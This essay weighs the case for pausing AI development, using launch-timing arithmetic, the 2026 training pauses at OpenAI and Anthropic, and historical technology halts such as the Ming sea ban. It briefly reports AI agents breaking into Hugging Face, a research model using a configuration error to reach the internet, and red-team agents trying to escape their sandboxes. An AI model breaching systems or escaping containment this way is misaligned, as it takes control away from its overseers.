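The eight-month wait is the easiest to check. If the risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, a year's delay saves about 2 percent of people from catastrophe in expectation. But about 2.5 percent of people die in an ordinary year, and a launch would have had an 80 percent chance of going well and saving them, so the delay also loses about 2 percent. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so there is little reason to wait. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the gain from a year's delay is about four times the loss, which justifies a much longer wait.

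The eight-month wait results mostly from the assumption that people would live long lives after launch. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would give a wait of about eleven years. No AI has yet slowed human ageing, so the shorter wait depends heavily on an untested medical forecast.

In many of the cases Bostrom considers, it is best to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before wide use, because safety researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. This gives little support to a pause today. But this timing assumes that whoever has the finished system can keep it contained and is willing to wait, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

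The best launch date also differs from person to person, because someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable. Haggstrom is 58, but in *full speed ahead* he still calls the acceleration he thinks the paper argues for abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper leaves future generations out of its calculations. If future generations counted as they did in *Astronomical Waste*, even a tiny gain in safety would justify all the waits in the table.

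## How closely do these episodes resemble a pause in AI?

Nobody has tried the kind of AI pause that opponents compare with Ming China. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks and covered only part of one company's work. The company itself decided when its safeguards were good enough for work to resume.

OpenAI announced a pause in some of its AI training on 18 August. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and it also had early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller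 runs and evaluations continued. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

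Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer and had resumed most of it by the end of August, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). It then postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, for its next model. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

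Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed it in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

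### What people are asking for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, each company thinks slowing down alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

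In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now so that safety work can keep up. In November he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

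Others, including Lifland (2026), want a real halt. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

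In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver must stop the car. The AI Safety Newsletter describes an open letter, signed by over 50,000 people, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), though an American law would bind only one country.

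### The episodes beside a pause

Proposals to pause AI range from two weeks at one company to a permanent worldwide ban, so no single historical episode could resemble them all. The table compares the six main episodes with a short pause like those of 2026 and with an indefinite worldwide ban. The row for Ming China covers only the sea ban, because productivity in China probably stopped growing before the Ming took power.

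| Episode | Cause | Scope | Reach | Length | Did the knowledge survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome's fall | Collapse | Many techniques | Western Europe | Two centuries or more for pottery in Britain | Partly, in books and in the eastern empire |
| Medieval Europe | Unclear, but not a decision | Productivity as a whole, while invention continued | Measured only in England | About 350 years | Yes |
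| Tasmania | Perhaps isolation | Bone tools, perhaps also fishing | One island | Over 3,000 years | Not on the island |
| Ottoman printing | Weak demand and some restrictions | Printing in Arabic script | One empire | About 230 years, then a century of little use | Yes |
| Ming sea ban | Decision | Private seafaring and ocean-going junks | One state | 196 years | Yes, except perhaps for the largest ships |
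| Tokugawa guns | Peace and decisions | Gun production and design | One country | About 250 years | Yes |
| Short AI pause | Decision | Some training of the most capable models | One company | 11 days to six weeks or more | Yes |
| Indefinite worldwide ban | Decision | AI above some level of capability | The world | No fixed end | Probably in files and papers, less certainly as skill |

A short pause differs from these episodes most in its length. The Ming sea ban lasted about 1,700 times as long as a six-week delay. Crafts usually disappear because the people who practise them die or move on without training anybody, and Anthropic's engineers won't forget how to pretrain a model in six weeks. Anyone judging from these episodes would therefore greatly overestimate how much skill a short pause would erode. A ten-year pause would be a closer match, since the United States lost the ability to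 make Fogbank in about that time.

In a race, however, how much a delay matters depends mainly on how far ahead the leader is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a year-long American pause would erase it. They might slow down, though, if they depend partly on copying American models.

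The waiting periods add up similarly. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to the level he fears. Waiting 14 days per generation would add 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half. These totals are probably too high, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

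The most important difference with a worldwide ban is that there would be no outsiders, and outsiders helped end the stops in Greece and Japan. Countries would have no neighbours to fall behind, so they would avoid much of the harm that people associate with the Ming and the Ottomans. But they would also have no foreign example of what they were missing, and nobody to copy from afterwards.

A ban can also end without pressure from foreign rivals. The Ming sea ban and the English law against gig mills both ended mainly for domestic reasons. So having no outsiders would probably make a worldwide ban last longer, but wouldn't make it permanent.

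Rome and Tasmania are poor guides to how much harm any AI pause would do, because nobody there chose to give up the technologies that were lost. Roman potteries closed as the economy around them broke up, whereas a government that halted AI training would leave the rest of the economy in place. Those losses were therefore greater than a pause would cause, but they do show that skills fade when few people practise them, which could also happen during a pause.

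The Japanese and Ottoman cases mislead in the other direction, because they make a long restriction look easier than it would be for AI. Demand for new guns and printed books was weak there, and demand for AI is much stronger. KTVU reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. The Ming sea ban is a better comparison here, because merchants could make a lot of money by breaking it, and many did. But smugglers needed only a boat and a quiet harbour, while the most capable AI still needs enormous data centres.

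The episodes also had nothing like the conditions for restarting that OpenAI and Anthropic set themselves. Zhu Yuanzhang, for example, didn't close the coast to give engineers time to make ships safer. In this respect, the pauses of 2026 are more like grounding an aircraft. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the American regulator let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed its software. Few people would call that technological stagnation. A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe also has a condition for ending, but nobody knows when or whether anyone could meet it.

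### How people chose the cases

Six episodes are a small sample, and they became famous largely because western Europe later grew rich. Without the Industrial Revolution, few people would ask why Ottoman Muslims printed so little or why Chinese merchants didn't sail to Portugal. Comparing each region with the most successful one also makes nearly every region look stagnant.

Choosing cases by their outcome can make a harmless policy look disastrous. Suppose 50 of 100 states restrict an important technology, and the restriction has no effect on whether a state declines. Ten of the restrictive states decline, and so do ten of the others. A writer who looks for states that restricted the technology and then declined will find ten examples. He will miss the 40 that restricted it and did not decline, and the ten that declined without restricting it. If he counted all 100, he would find the same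 rate of decline, 20 percent, in both groups.

England would be among the 40. It heavily regulated printing and banned gig mills for 258 years, yet it was the first country to industrialise. Hardly anyone cites it as an example of what happens to countries that restrict technology.

The people who choose the cases also tend to already hold a view. Al Olama promotes AI for a government, and Human Progress was arguing against the 2023 open letter. On the other side, AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, and Maas looked for technologies that people had left unbuilt. AI Impacts did at least say in advance what would count as a case, which makes its list easier to criticise and correct.

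A fair sample would include attempts to stop a technology regardless of how they turned out. A historian could take every proposal made to the English Parliament between 1550 and 1850 to restrict a machine, or every scientific moratorium since 1945. Many of these cases would probably be dull. Some bans would have failed within a year because nobody enforced them, others would have stopped machines that didn't work anyway, and many cases would have been short halts after accidents.

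The sample would also contain long local bans that did little lasting damage. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from 1900 to 1925, and South Africa had no national television service until 1976 because its government had opposed one. Neither place became a standard cautionary example, presumably because both could buy the finished technology from abroad once they changed their minds. A few cases would be worldwide. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country eventually agreed to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though manufacturers had substitutes for most uses.

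Even this sample would have gaps. Researchers sometimes abandon an idea before anyone proposes a ban, which leaves no law or petition to count. The cases also influence each other, since people who propose a moratorium often cite earlier ones. And the sample might contain hundreds of short or local stops but almost no indefinite worldwide bans on a technology that many powerful groups wanted and could not replace. Better historical research could therefore considerably improve estimates for a short pause, but estimates for a permanent worldwide ban would still rest mostly on theory.

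### How beliefs about the past shape forecasts of AI

People also choose which history to draw on when they predict what AI will do. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology changes over time, rather than about AI itself. They call people who expect a profound transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-term forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that useful long-term forecasts are possible.

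The best-known transformationalist theory came from the computer scientist Vernor Vinge. He expected technology to keep accelerating and machines eventually to improve themselves, and in 1993 he added that people would race to build such machines because the advantage would be so large. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea to all of history. He argued that each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but a new one then takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole will also level off in an S-curve.

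Early data can hardly tell these views apart. On the usual S-curve, the growth rate is

r × (1 − y/K)

where y is the level reached so far, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very beginning. An exponential grows at r throughout. When a technology has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the S-curve is still growing at 99 percent of r, and at 10 percent of the ceiling it is growing at 90 percent of r. The difference becomes obvious only around halfway, when the growth rate has fallen by half. Before then, a forecaster has to guess the ceiling, and often does so from a favourite piece of history.

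Both methods have produced bad forecasts. Starting from the growth of coal output, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. Internet use is now around 92 percent in the United States and still rising.

Fisher and Severini find similar assumptions behind forecasts that look more neutral. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of AI experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and people who take human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to reply. This selection bias is the same problem as choosing historical cases by their outcome. It is a good reason to distrust the surveys' exact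 dates, but it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong.

*Making AI Inevitable* analyzes what people have written, so it can't show how much learning different history would change anyone's forecast. Some of its skeptical evidence is also out of date. It suggests that AI improving itself may be "a mirage", at least with current ways of training. But according to Business Standard, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding doesn't rebut the skeptics' other argument, that bottlenecks elsewhere could still hold back the economy.

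People who expect AI to transform the world are on both sides of the debate over a pause. Häggström and Barnett both expect this, but they disagree about whether to stop. Someone who doubts it has less reason to care either way, since pausing an ordinary technology would sacrifice little and prevent little harm.

Fisher and Severini argue that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. If every company thinks its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, each has a reason to get there first, and nobody stops. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were trying to change that expectation as much as the technology. But companies also have a commercial incentive to race, because one that stops alone may lose customers even if its managers don't believe superintelligence is inevitable.

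### What follows if AI has no precedent

Someone might reject all these comparisons because nothing like AI has existed before, and that objection has some merit. A steam engine could help make parts for a better engine, but it couldn't design one. Sultans also didn't have to worry about printing presses acting on their own, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

If the objection is right, opponents of a pause can no longer cite Ming China and the Ottomans as warnings, or take reassurance from the fact that most past technologies turned out well. Supporters can no longer cite nuclear power, human cloning and the test-ban treaty as evidence that restraint can work. People tend to apply the objection only to the other side's examples. Barnett argues that the risks of AI are not fundamentally unique, but he expects unprecedented economic growth from it. Supporters who call the danger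 unprecedented often cite past treaties to show that countries could agree to prevent it.

Past cases are useful for judging whether rivals would cheat on an AI pause, whether officials would lose interest and whether skilled staff would gradually leave. AI may be new, but a pause would be a rule that some people make and others try to evade, and there are thousands of years of evidence about such rules. Past cases are much less useful for estimating how many diseases advanced AI would cure or how likely it is to kill everyone. Evidence about those questions has to come mainly from studying AI itself, for example by testing what models can do and how they behave when given no sign that they are being monitored.

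A lack of precedent can justify caution about bans as well as caution about AI. Superintelligence might do harm that nobody could undo, which is a reason to wait. But no government has ever enforced a permanent worldwide ban on a technology this useful and this widely wanted, and the effects of trying could also be hard to reverse. A pause of a few weeks or months at one company avoids both risks, though it provides very little extra time.
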